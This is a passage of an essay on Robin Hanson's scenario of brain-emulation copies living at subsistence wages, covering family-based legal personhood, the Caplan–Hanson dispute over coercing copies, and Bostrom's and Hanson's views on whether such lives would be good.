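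Wealthy families would then have to choose between more members and richer ones. Suppose two families each have investments that pay 10,000 dollars a day, and every member's wage just covers its running cost of 5 dollars a day. One family has a million members, who each get an extra cent. The other has a thousand, who each get an extra 10 dollars and so live on three times their running cost. Half the wealth belongs to comfortable copies, but 999 copies in every thousand are poor. Almost all of this society is at subsistence if we count minds, but only half of it is if we count families.

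A commenter under *Superintelligence 18* suggests making the family the legal person, with one vote and one basic income regardless of how many members it has. A family that copied itself too often would make only itself poorer. Others object that careful families would have to defend their property against more efficient ones, and that someone would need power to enforce the rules. It is also unclear when a member who had changed greatly should be free to leave. The commenter proposes a yearly quota of departures tied to economic growth, but this would bring back the limit on numbers that the scheme was meant to avoid.

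### Would these lives be good?

On Econlib, Caplan quotes Hanson's reminder that near-subsistence wages applied to almost all animals and to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and still apply to a billion people, which Hanson calls "by far the usual case". Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better on hearing that their child was headed for the same fate. Hanson answers that he thought the point worth remembering and wasn't telling anyone to stop worrying.

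Low pay would mean something different for copies than it did for farm workers. An Italian labourer whose wage bought only one bare-bones basket of goods had little meat or fuel, whoever employed him. A copy paid only enough to cover its running cost might live in a virtual palace or in constant pain. The machine would cost the same either way, so we could learn little about the copy's life from its pay.

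In his stronger objection, Caplan asks why the people who create copies would not use hunger, exhaustion and sickness as threats if these are optional. Hanson replies, as he does in their dispute over docility, that harsh treatment suits only simple work. Caplan says the research behind this claim was based on workers who could quit. He points to the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of Stalin and produced a bomb quickly. In his view, Soviet and Nazi labour camps were unproductive because they existed to crush enemies.

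The Soviet example shows that scientists can do difficult work in fear, but not that fear improved their work. Still, Hanson's answer gives owners a reason to be kind to copies only as far as kindness is profitable. A copy that could leave, or that belonged to a family with its own machines, would be better protected than one that relied on its owner's judgement about productivity.

In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson compares people who reject such a world to parents who consider disowning a child. He asks them to look closely first at how these descendants would live, what they would enjoy and how they would criticise us. He says that foragers despised the life of farmers, and farmers despised the life of industrial workers. But if people still reject such descendants after looking closely, he cannot confidently say they are wrong.

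Most copies might exist for only a few hours, and Bostrom notes that switching one off is in a sense killing a person. He also thinks it is unclear whether copies would be happy working all the time, though happiness might help them work. In the long run, he warns, minds that compete for wages might stop being conscious if consciousness gave them no competitive advantage, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit.

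Hanson expects most copies to think it good to be a copy. Their opinion would be some evidence that their lives were good, since they would know those lives better than we do. But copies would be made from people who agreed to it and whom lenders then chose, so their minds would have been selected for this opinion before the work began. Human contentment is open to a similar doubt if, as Hanson believes, our tastes evolved because they helped our ancestors multiply, although no employer chose our ancestors for being content with low pay.
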